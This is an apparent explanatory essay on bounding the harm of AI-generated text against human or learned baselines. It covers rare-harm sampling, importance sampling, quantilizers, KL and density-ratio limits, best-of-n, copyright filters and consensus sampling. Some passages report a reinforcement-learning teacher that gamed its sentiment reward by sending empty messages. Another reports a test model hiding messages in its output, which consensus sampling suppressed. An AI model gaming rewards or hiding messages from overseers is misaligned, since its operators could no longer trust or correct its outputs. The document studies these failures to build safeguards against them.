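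People disagree about harm as well. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two annotators read 500 sentences and decided which ones they would remove from a training corpus. They agreed on 85% of the decisions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so annotators would probably disagree less about ordinary text. In the study by Wu and colleagues, doctors with precise definitions agreed much more closely. Three experts rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and their ratings were at most two points apart for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. An auditor should ask for similarly precise definitions, and for the baseline according to both the average rater and the strictest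 reasonable one.

Anyone who publishes a text collection could make this work easier by including the standard report card that *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes for training data. The card would show the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the frequency of several kinds of harmful content per million tokens. It would help an operator choose between collections, but not measure the harm of replies in a particular context.

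### What a harmless sample shows

To measure the baseline's harm in a particular context, an auditor collects human replies and counts the harmful ones. For a good baseline the count will often be zero, but harmful replies may still occur at a rate too low for the sample to catch. If a fraction r of replies are harmful, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no harmful replies can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

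A hundred thousand samples without a harmful text show only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. An AI system with C = 100 could then produce harmful text in up to 3 of every 1,000 replies. To claim a cap of one in a million at the same C, the operator would need to show that the baseline rate is below one in a hundred million, which would take about 300 million human replies with no harmful ones. Even if all 606 plans that the doctors wrote were harmless, they would show only that the baseline rate is below about 0.5%.

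*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a slightly stricter version of the rule. Its method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives both a lower and an upper limit and divides the 5% chance of error between them. If none of n samples is harmful, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n for large n. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,000 tokens of output contained nothing harmful, but the upper limit was still 26% because those tokens made up only about a dozen replies.

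An auditor can cover more prompts with the same number of replies by collecting one reply to each of 100,000 prompts instead of 100,000 replies to one prompt. The result is valid only for the average over those prompts. It gives no protection against a user who seeks out the worst prompt, so malicious requests need a separate sample.

All of this concerns how often harmful texts occur, but the bound uses expected harm, which also depends on severity. Suppose that one reply in a thousand does 1 unit of harm and one in ten million does a million units. The common harm adds 0.001 to the baseline, and the rare one adds 0.1. A sample of 100,000 replies has a 99% chance of missing the rare harm. An auditor who missed it would report a baseline of about 0.001 and, for C = 10, a cap of 0.01, when the true cap is 1.01. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of medical safety studies in which experts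 review a sample of answers, because such reviews can't systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most.

The rule of three can still limit expected harm if no single text can do more than a known amount of harm, H. Harmful texts missing from the sample then add at most 3H/n to the baseline. In the example, H is a million and n is 100,000, so they add at most 30 units, or 300 after multiplying by C = 10. Without a ceiling on the harm one text can do, no sample size is large enough to limit expected harm. A commenter on Jermyn's post pointed out that the guarantee depends on such a ceiling, and Jermyn replied that he doubted there were useful ones.

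The public record may be better evidence of how often human writing leads to disaster than any sample of texts. If people write a trillion messages a year and at most ten of them lead to disasters, the rate is at most one per hundred billion messages. This estimate requires no labeling of texts. But it is an average over all contexts, and the relevant messages are replies to the few people who want help causing a disaster. For those requests, having the system refuse outright is probably safer than relying on a measured baseline.

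### Estimating harms too rare to sample

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sample of a model's replies can be just as misleading as a sample of people's. The study gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply to each. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

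Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If m(y) is the probability of a reply under the model of interest and g(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) · Σ [m(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives harmful replies one time in 10,000 and the altered model gives each of them a thousand times as often. Out of 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts for only a thousandth, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct one in 10,000. Direct sampling would probably have found nothing.

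Angell and colleagues make the altered model by comparing the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to the model's activity as it writes. If the alteration is too strong, the altered model produces harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write, and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore mix the two models' probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens, and tune these settings on a tenth of the requests. The method generally matched direct estimates from 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

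The estimates also varied with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without designing the rephrasings to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rephrasing. A baseline measured for one prompt may therefore be far off for a paraphrase of it. However, the variation is predictable in the aggregate. The researchers used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast fairly accurately the highest probability of a harmful reply among the other 70%.

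Nobody can alter people in this way or compute the probability of what they write, so importance sampling can't measure the harm of a human baseline directly. It can measure the harm of a learned base, but differences between that base and human writing add a separate error. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm, a modest number of samples will usually include no examples of it, and the estimate will be too low.

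With people, an auditor can at least oversample by collecting extra replies from the groups most likely to write harmful ones. Visokay and colleagues did this with websites. They included all of the roughly 900 most central domains in each snapshot, most of which a random sample would have missed, and gave them their proper weight afterwards. Oversampling gives a better estimate of the harm from the oversampled groups, but it doesn't tighten the upper limit for everyone else.

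Nazeri and colleagues object that importance sampling gives only an estimate, with no proof of its accuracy. Their own method gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, which is certain to hold if the judge of harm is right. It treats all the replies a model could write as a tree in which each branch adds one token. A search follows the branches that seem both probable and likely to lead to harm. When the text so far is harmful, the method adds that text's probability to a running total and stops following the branch. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm because it covers only some of the harmful replies, so a poor search lowers the bound but doesn't make it false.

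The argument assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. This is reasonable for a list of bomb ingredients, but not for a dangerous instruction if the next sentence tells the reader never to follow it. In three of the experiments, text counted as harmful if it contained any term on a forbidden list, so a warning that mentioned one of those terms would have counted as harmful.

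Direct sampling can miss harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling found no harmful replies, so its lower limit on their probability was zero. With the same budget, the tree search proved a lower limit of 1.34 in a million at one setting. That limit would refute an operator's claim that the model gives harmful replies to this question less than once in a million times.

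However, a lower bound can't confirm such a claim, because the operator has to show that the baseline is no higher than stated, which requires an upper bound. In a test of another model, on a question about explosives, the search proved a probability of at least 2 in 100 trillion. The upper limit from direct sampling was still 26%, so the true value could be anywhere in between.

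## Using a trained model in place of human writing

A particular 200-token reply will almost certainly not appear in any sample of human writing, so samples can't show how likely people are to write it. A trained language model assigns a probability to every text, so its probability can be used instead.

Let m(y) be the probability of text y under the learned base. Since the operator can compute m(y), a system can keep q(y) ≤ A · m(y) for some chosen A. Suppose that the learned base never overestimates the human probability of a text by more than a factor B, so that m(y) ≤ B · p(y) for every y. Then

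q(y) ≤ A · m(y) ≤ A · B · p(y),

and the harm bound holds with C = A · B. With A = 10 and B = 3, the AI does at most 30 times the baseline harm.

B is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on p. Samples can show that a claimed B is too low. If 1% of the model's replies recommend some quack remedy and only 0.1% of people's replies do, the model must give at least one of those replies at least ten times its probability in human writing, so B is at least 10. But no sample can show that B is at most 10, since the text with the highest ratio may never turn up. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about two other measures of the gap between a model and its training data, which in general nobody can estimate because both depend on the data's unknown probabilities.

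### What training leaves unchecked

Training adjusts a model to give human texts more probability by lowering its average loss over them. The loss on a text y is −log₂ m(y) bits, where m(y) is the probability the model gives y. The average loss is lowest when m equals p, the distribution of human texts. The excess over that minimum is the KL divergence, which is the average of log₂ [p(y)/m(y)] over human texts.

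Texts that people never write don't enter this average. The loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something people do write, but giving some probability to something people never write raises the loss only by leaving slightly less for everything else. Suppose a model puts 1 part in 10,000 of its probability on texts that no person would write and divides the rest exactly as people would. B is then infinite, because the model gives some probability to texts that have zero probability under human writing. But each human text still gets 0.9999 of its proper probability, which adds only −log₂ 0.9999, or about 0.00014 bits, to the loss per document. A document of 200 tokens, each given a probability of 0.3, has a loss of about 347 bits, so nobody would notice the increase, especially as nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

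A system that just samples from this model writes one of the inhuman texts once in 10,000 replies. But if the proxy score favours those texts, a quantilizer with C = 100, measured against the learned base, produces them 1% of the time, and one with C = 10,000 produces nothing else. Measuring the human baseline would not reveal the harm these texts do. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, because the problem here comes from using a score to choose among an imitator's outputs.

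One reason a well-trained model may give such texts some probability is that it is too simple for its data. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. For decades these assigned human text higher probabilities than more sophisticated models did, but they wrote mostly nonsense. Today's models seldom write gibberish, but they still can't do some tasks. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers texts that state a large number and then its prime factors. An author can pick the primes first and multiply them, so the factors in the corpus are always correct. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which is probably infeasible for large ones. Even with more data, it will put most of its probability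 on wrong factors, which no text in the corpus contains.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that examples of good text can't solve this problem by themselves. Their remedy is to let the learner query whether particular texts are invalid. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem if the learner must return a model of the original kind, but only polynomially if it may return something more flexible. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) describes a scheme that needs fewer queries when the models that fit the data well already produce valid outputs reasonably often. For a learned base, each query would ask whether a person might have written the text. Reviewers can probably answer this for gross nonsense, but subtler cases will be hard. Even if a large sample of outputs contains nothing inhuman, the rule of three implies that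 the model could still produce rare inhuman texts, which a quantilizer could make C times as common.

Training does control the opposite ratio, p(y)/m(y), which measures how much the model underestimates the probability of what people write. Chen and colleagues bound the share of human writing for which this ratio is at least N. The share cannot exceed the excess loss, in natural-log units (nats), divided by ln(N/e). With an excess of 1 nat, at most 17% of human writing can be a thousand or more times too improbable under the model. The excess loss generally grows with the length of the text, but they prove that this share need not, and they saw the same pattern in models they trained on a graph-reasoning task.

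This means the best human answers will usually have enough probability in the learned base for a quantilizer or best-of-n to find them, so the output can be useful. But a good score on this measure is no evidence of safety, because the model with 1 part in 10,000 of inhuman text scores almost perfectly.

### An additive bound for the model's errors

If no text can do more than h_max units of harm, the operator can replace B with a number that stays finite. Let δ be the total variation distance between the learned base and human writing, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts. It equals the sum of m(y) − p(y) over all the texts that the model overestimates. Those overestimates can add at most δ · h_max to the expected harm, so E_m[h] ≤ E_p[h] + δ · h_max. If the AI stays within C times the learned base, then

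E_q[h] ≤ C · (E_p[h] + δ · h_max).

The repair works well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes. In the example with inhuman texts, δ is 0.0001. If the baseline harm is 0.1, C = 10 and no text does more than 100 units of harm, the bound is 10 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 1.1, only slightly above the bound of 1 for a perfect model. If the worst text could do a million units of harm, the bound rises to 1,001.

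It also needs a value for δ, and the training loss doesn't provide a good one. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the excess loss in nats, but the operator doesn't know the excess, and the bound can be loose even when the excess is known. In the example the excess is 0.0001 nats, so the inequality gives δ ≤ 0.007, seventy times the true value. For a reply of two hundred tokens with an excess of 0.01 nats per token, it gives δ ≤ 1, which is true of any two distributions.

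An operator could avoid δ by measuring the harm of the learned base directly, since E_q[h] ≤ C · E_m[h] holds whatever people write. Samples from a model are easy to generate, and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues can measure fairly rare harms. But this gives up much of the advantage of using human writing as a baseline. People have a long record of reading and reacting to human texts, while the texts that matter most here are ones no person has written, and a judge may not recognise what is harmful about them.

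### What training guarantees against limited tests

Cao and Vempala prove that training makes a model hard to tell apart from its data, in a precise but limited sense. A distinguisher is a test that takes the text so far and the next k tokens and outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over positions in human documents. For example, a test for a dangerous dose has an advantage of 0.01 if the model recommends such doses one percentage point more often than people do.

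They argue that any successful test could also be used to improve the model. If a test has advantage a, making the continuations it flags slightly less likely lowers the average loss per token by at least a²/4k. A slightly larger network can make this correction, so if training one lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no test up to a given size has an advantage above ε. With probability at least 0.9, comparing two sizes of network is enough, without knowing what the tests are.

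For harms that such a test can detect, ε can replace δ in the additive bound, but it can't replace B, because an advantage is a difference between probabilities, not a ratio. Suppose that people recommend a dangerous dose once in a million replies and the model does so once in a thousand. The difference is just under 0.001, so the model passes with ε = 0.001, even though it recommends dangerous doses a thousand times as often as people do. An AI with C = 100 could then recommend them 10% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the learned base were exact. The theorem's bound on the model's size grows with 1/ε⁴, so making ε ten times smaller may require a network ten thousand times as large.

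The theorem applies to recurrent networks whose training finds the lowest possible loss, which practical training doesn't guarantee. The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average, which may be a bigger problem. A model can be far off in rare contexts and still pass every test on average, and a system that searches for high scores will score highest in exactly the contexts where its base model is wrong.

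### Why unfamiliar situations make odd behaviour cheap

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this problem persists however much human data the model learns from. They study systems that maximise a score under a limit on their KL divergence from a learned base model, averaged over the system's own outputs. This limit is weaker than a cap on the density ratio, even when the base matches human writing exactly. They first point out that a system can diverge greatly from people even when both diverge little from the base. For example, a system that samples from the model with the inhuman texts has no divergence from its base, and people diverge from that base by only 0.00014 bits, but the system's divergence from people is infinite.

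Their main theorem is about an idealised learner, a Bayesian imitator. It treats every computer program that could predict human behaviour as a hypothesis. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, so simple programs count for more. The imitator reweights the programs by how well they predicted the human data, then takes the weighted average of their predictions as its own.

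Suppose all the data come from before 2030. One program predicts that people will answer questions as they always have. Another predicts that they will do so until 2030 and then write whatever gets the highest score. Both fit the data equally well, so the data can't change their relative weights. If the second program is ten bits longer, its weight stays at 1/1,024 of the first one's. Every program has a variant with the same addition, so in 2030 the imitator gives at least about 1/1,024 of its probability to the score-maximising behaviour. An AI allowed up to 100 times the imitator's probability could then behave that way about 10% of the time, even though no person would.

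In the general theorem, the date can be any event that has never happened before. Let Δ be the number of bits needed to describe the event, the score and how close to the best score the behaviour must come, plus a constant for the code that searches for that behaviour. Then some behaviour with a near-maximal score has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator. The proof bounds the density ratio of every sequence of actions by 2^Δ, so a cap on the ratio has the same problem.

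The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, there are fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A system can also imitate people perfectly until something new happens, then use its whole allowance for differing from them at that moment.

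How worrying this is depends on Δ. C = 100 corresponds to only 6.6 bits, less than one character of ordinary computer code, and a program that searches for high-scoring behaviour is surely longer. If the program were 100 bits long, its share of the prediction would be about 10⁻³⁰, and multiplying that by 100 would leave it negligible. So the theorem doesn't show that a small multiple on a single reply fails. It is a much bigger problem for generous limits, or for a limit that restarts with every reply, because fifteen replies at 100 times the base allow about 100 bits. Odd behaviour that is simpler than maximising a score may also need far fewer bits.

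### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored from 0 to 1 by a separate sentiment model. Mixtral also served as the teacher's learned base, and the researchers built the teacher so that its total KL divergence from this base over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so 10 nats correspond to a ratio of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and 20 nats to about 485 million. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because it received much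 less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tends to answer these with empty replies, which count as neutral and receive a reward of 0.5. The first empty messages used much of the budget, but once the transcript was full of empty lines, Mixtral gave more of them a high probability, so further silence used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence but used nearly all of its budget in the attempt, with moderate success.

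Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Plain Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the conversation's length without raising the budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though each token now had less of the budget. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per token.

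The learned base may be to blame. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. This seems likely, but it is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in human data. The reward was also poor, and without an exact human base for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the damage a better base would have prevented. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't test the claim that score-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. It does show quite clearly that once a system has made the unlikely switch to a simple habit, continuing it can add little to the system's divergence from the base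 model.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that unfamiliar situations are a problem for the score too. A system that can work out what would earn a reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would look like there. Someone replied that rewards extend further than behaviour, since one can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it are things one would never do oneself. The reply seems right about goals that are easy to recognise, and the gap between score and base will be widest for those goals. Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of a conversation looks normal as well as its individual tokens. A summary would expose this teacher at once, but the check,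 like any test, could miss other oddities.

### A base that underestimates on purpose

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to use a different learned base, the pessimistic imitator from their earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of the most credible models of the person it imitates and gives each option the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives three possible next words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the person to choose.

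If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives any text more probability than the person would, so it gives probability zero to text the person would never write. This makes B equal to 1 in the chain of ratios, so a system within C times the pessimistic base is also within C times human writing. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a chosen fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model has a starting weight of w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this lower bound is 99%.

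The system may have to abstain when the models disagree. Suppose their disagreement removes 1% of the probability at each token. Over two hundred tokens, 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, is left. With C = 10, the system may multiply this by ten, so it can still answer every time. If the disagreement removes 2% per token, only 1.8% is left, and the system must abstain at least 82% of the time. If a person writes the whole reply whenever the system abstains, the multiple rises to at most C + 1, a small drawback compared with the time the person spends writing.

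The need for help does fade as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite expected total, at most

|𝒜| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |𝒜| is the number of options at each step. For the values above and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this would allow about 6 × 10²⁴ steps on which the imitator asks at least half the time, so the guarantee has no practical value at that scale.

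Their simulation went much better than the bound suggests. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But Cohen and colleagues had deliberately included the true model among the half million. They concede that there will always be some mismatch between the models and real people, and that they have no general advice on setting α.

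Nobody knows how to compute anything close to the pessimistic imitator for a language model. No one seems to have tested a pessimistic base on a language model since Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the proxy score instead, by training the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar replies. In its experiments, systems that maximised this score did better without a KL penalty than with one. This approach may well make a proxy safer to optimise, but it gives no bound relative to human writing.

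The obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives a text. Jermyn similarly suggested staying within the limit relative to each of several models. If three models each assign 1 part in 10,000 of their probability to inhuman texts, taking the minimum removes all of these errors if the texts differ from model to model, and none if they are the same. Models with similar designs and training data will probably share their simplest mistakes, which are the ones a system will exploit according to the theorem, so an auditor should at least ask how differently the operator trained them. Cohen and colleagues call such an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but where the outcome could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

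## Generating text that stays within the limit

An operator can directly enforce only the limit relative to the learned base, q(y) ≤ A · m(y). The methods below do this in different ways, and some allow a larger A than their settings indicate.

### Returning the best of several drafts

Best-of-n is the simplest method:

1. Draw n texts independently from the base.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
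3. Return the text with the highest score.

The procedure can output a text y only if at least one of the n draws is y. The chance of that is at most n · m(y), so the density ratio never exceeds n. This holds for any way of choosing among the n draws, even if the score used to choose is badly flawed.

The exact ratio depends on how well the text scores. Let F be the share of the base's probability on texts that score lower than y. Any of the n draws can be y, and the other n − 1 must then score lower, so

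q(y) ≈ n · F^(n−1) · m(y).

The approximation ignores the chance of drawing y twice, which is tiny for all but very short texts. When no two texts have the same score, the exact probability is (F + m(y))ⁿ − Fⁿ, the chance that every draw scores no higher than y minus the chance that every draw scores lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula. If the outputs are continuous, draws never repeat and the simpler formula is exact. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through such a case, with outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

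With n = 10, the best text has a ratio of almost 10. A text that scores higher than 90% of the base has a ratio of 3.9, and a text in the middle has a ratio of 0.02. Best-of-10 picks a text outside the top tenth 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), which a quantilizer with C = 10 never does. Its average score is therefore somewhat lower for the same worst-case guarantee.

For very short answers, the ratio can stay well below n. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ. The better one starts with probability 1/2, so it can become at most twice as likely, because its probability can't exceed 1.

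An exact quantilizer is harder to build because the operator has to know which score separates the top tenth from the rest. If the operator estimates this cut-off from a sample and sets it so high that only 5% of the base passes, the ratio is 20. A safer approximation is to draw 100 texts, keep the ten with the highest scores and return one of those at random. Each draw has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so the ratio is at most 100 × 1/10 = 10, whatever the scores are. On the thousand replies scored from 1 to 1,000, the average score with this method is about 946, compared with 950.5 for the exact quantilizer and about 910 for best-of-10.

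Best-of-n requires generating and scoring n drafts, but not knowing their probabilities. It fails when the system draws more drafts than its operator counts. If the system keeps drawing until a draft scores above some threshold, and one in a thousand does, the ratio is 1,000. If each reply is the best of ten drafts, a user who presses "regenerate" four times and keeps the best reply has chosen among fifty drafts.

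### Rejecting drafts that a safe model would rarely write

Best-of-n needs many samples when the base model rarely writes good answers. A model tuned for usefulness may write one on the first attempt, but nothing limits its density ratio. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes how to filter such a model's output using a safer model.

"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" takes as its safe model one that never saw a given copyrighted work in training, so any resemblance to the work is a coincidence. A model is k-near access-free if its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. Under the stricter of the paper's two main measures of divergence, no text is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, which is a limit on the density ratio. To avoid training a separate safe model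 for every work, the paper's method is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one part, and train a model on each part. For any work, at least one of the two models hasn't seen it. This method doesn't carry over directly to harm, because nobody can arrange for each kind of harmful text to appear in only one part. The paper also suggests training the safe model on a small, carefully checked dataset, which seems closer to what an operator needs here.

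Let t(y) be the probability of text y under the tuned model, and let m(y) now be its probability under the safe model. The filter, which they call CP-k, works as follows:

1. Draw a text y from the tuned model.
2. Compute log₂ [t(y) / m(y)].
3. If the result is at most k, return y. Otherwise discard it and start again.

Discarding some texts makes the others more likely. If a fraction ν of drafts pass, the probability of each text that can pass is divided by ν, so the final ratio is at most 2^k/ν. With k = 5 and ν = 1/2, the limit rises from 32 to 64. The system must generate 1/ν drafts on average and compute the probability of each under both models.

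A smoother version returns y with probability min{1, 2^k · m(y)/t(y)}. With k = 5, the first version always rejects a draft with t(y)/m(y) = 33, while the smoother one returns it 97% of the time. The bound on the final ratio has the same formula, with ν measured for the smoother rule.

The bound depends on ν, the fraction of drafts that pass, which varies with the prompt. If only 1% of drafts pass for some prompt, k = 5 allows a ratio of 3,200. An operator who can't measure ν for every prompt can cap the number of attempts instead. A single attempt returns y with probability at most 2^k · m(y), so if the system abstains after T failed attempts, the final ratio is at most T · 2^k. With k = 5 and T = 2, the ratio is at most 64 for every prompt, and the system abstains a quarter of the time if half of all drafts pass.

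Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on an image generator. They trained the generator on a standard collection of small photographs plus many copies of two other images, which made up about 2% of the data. With k = 500, the filter passed 96.5% of drafts, and none of 2,000 outputs was a copy of either image. The filter could easily separate the copies because their ratios were much higher than those of the other images.

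The formal limit was a ratio of about 2⁵⁰¹, or more than 10¹⁵⁰. Vyas and colleagues argue that even this limit may be informative, because a safe model would generate any particular image with probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. That argument is fair for exact copying but doesn't apply to harm, because very many different texts can do the same harm. Their combined probability under the safe model might be one in a million, and multiplying that by 10¹⁵⁰ gives a bound far above 1, which rules nothing out.

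### Taking the lower of two probabilities

Vyas and colleagues also propose giving each text the lower of the probabilities that two models assign to it, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Before rescaling, they add up to 1 − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between the models. A text's rescaled probability is therefore at most 1/(1 − δ) times its probability under either model, or 10 times if δ is 0.9.

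Suppose that each of the two models returns its own memorised text half the time and that they otherwise write alike. The distance between them is 0.5. Taking the minimum of their probabilities for each text and rescaling removes both memorised texts and makes every other text exactly twice as likely as before.

The system can sample from this distribution by drawing from the first model and applying the smoother filter with k = 0, using the second model as the safe one. When the distance between the models is 0.9, one draft in ten passes. If no text can come from both models, no draft passes, and no system could stay within a finite ratio of both.

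Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator also takes a minimum but doesn't rescale it. This avoids the factor of 1/(1 − δ), but the imitator then needs help from a person.

In their language-model experiment, Vyas and colleagues took the minimum one token at a time, which requires no rejected drafts. They trained two models on separate parts of the web collection C4, combined them and did this at two sizes:

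| Parameters per model | Loss of a single model | Loss after combining | Average limit per token, in bits | Limit as a share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.87 | 3.78 | 0.508 | 13% |
| 350 million | 3.20 | 3.16 | 0.228 | 7% |

Combining the models for protection slightly improved their predictions. A limit of 0.228 bits lets a token be about 1.17 times as likely as under either original model. But these factors multiply from token to token, so a limit per token is much weaker than the same limit on a whole text. The figures are also averages over contexts from the training data, and a system that searches for high scores may reach contexts where the two models disagree much more. Vyas and colleagues didn't measure the ratio for complete texts.

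### Consensus among models that may not all be safe

Filtering against a safe model requires knowing that it is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need only assume that some of the models in a group are safe, without knowing which. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the largest number of attempts. For a text y, let a(y) be its average probability over all the models, and let b(y) be the average of its s smallest probabilities. The procedure is:

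1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a text y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
3. Return y with probability b(y)/a(y).
4. If the text is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. An unsafe model gives some text a probability of 0.5, while the two safe ones give it probabilities of one in a million and three in a million. Then b(y) is two in a million and a(y) is about 0.167. The system draws this text often, but returns it only about 12 of every million times it draws it. If all three models gave the text the same probability, the system would return it every time.

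Each attempt draws y with probability a(y) and returns it with probability b(y)/a(y), so the probability that it draws and returns y is a(y) · b(y)/a(y) = b(y). Over R attempts, the probability of returning y is at most R · b(y). Since b(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give y, it can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Multiplying by the harm h(y) and summing over all texts shows that the expected harm is at most R times the average harm of the s safest models, counting abstention as harmless.

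The drawback is that the system sometimes returns nothing. A single attempt succeeds with probability Z, the sum of b(y) over all texts, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This bound is about 35% for R = 10 and 1% for R = 44.

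The true factor in this example is well below 44. It never exceeds 1/Z, because rescaling b(y) to add up to one multiplies it by 1/Z, so the harm here is at most ten times the safe average, however large R is. An operator who knows the overlap can therefore set R high and rarely abstain. Otherwise, the operator can rely only on R to limit the harm. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

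This helps with errors in learned bases. If at least s of the models give each text no more than B times its human probability, then b(y) ≤ B · p(y) and the density ratio relative to human writing is at most R · B. The s models can differ from text to text. For example, with three models and s = 2, an inhuman text can be generated only if at least two of the models give it nonzero probability.

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments with three sources, one of which hid messages in its output. The first experiment used random 64-bit strings and messages of 1 to 16 bits. As the theory predicts, the sampler suppressed longer messages more strongly, because ordinary sources are less likely to produce them by accident. A uniformly random source produces a given 16-bit message once in 65,536 strings on average.

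The second experiment used an image model and 30 prompts. Picking a source at random would have returned an image with a hidden message a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such image in 30 trials at any setting of R. It abstained in 37% of trials with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and 0% with R = 4.

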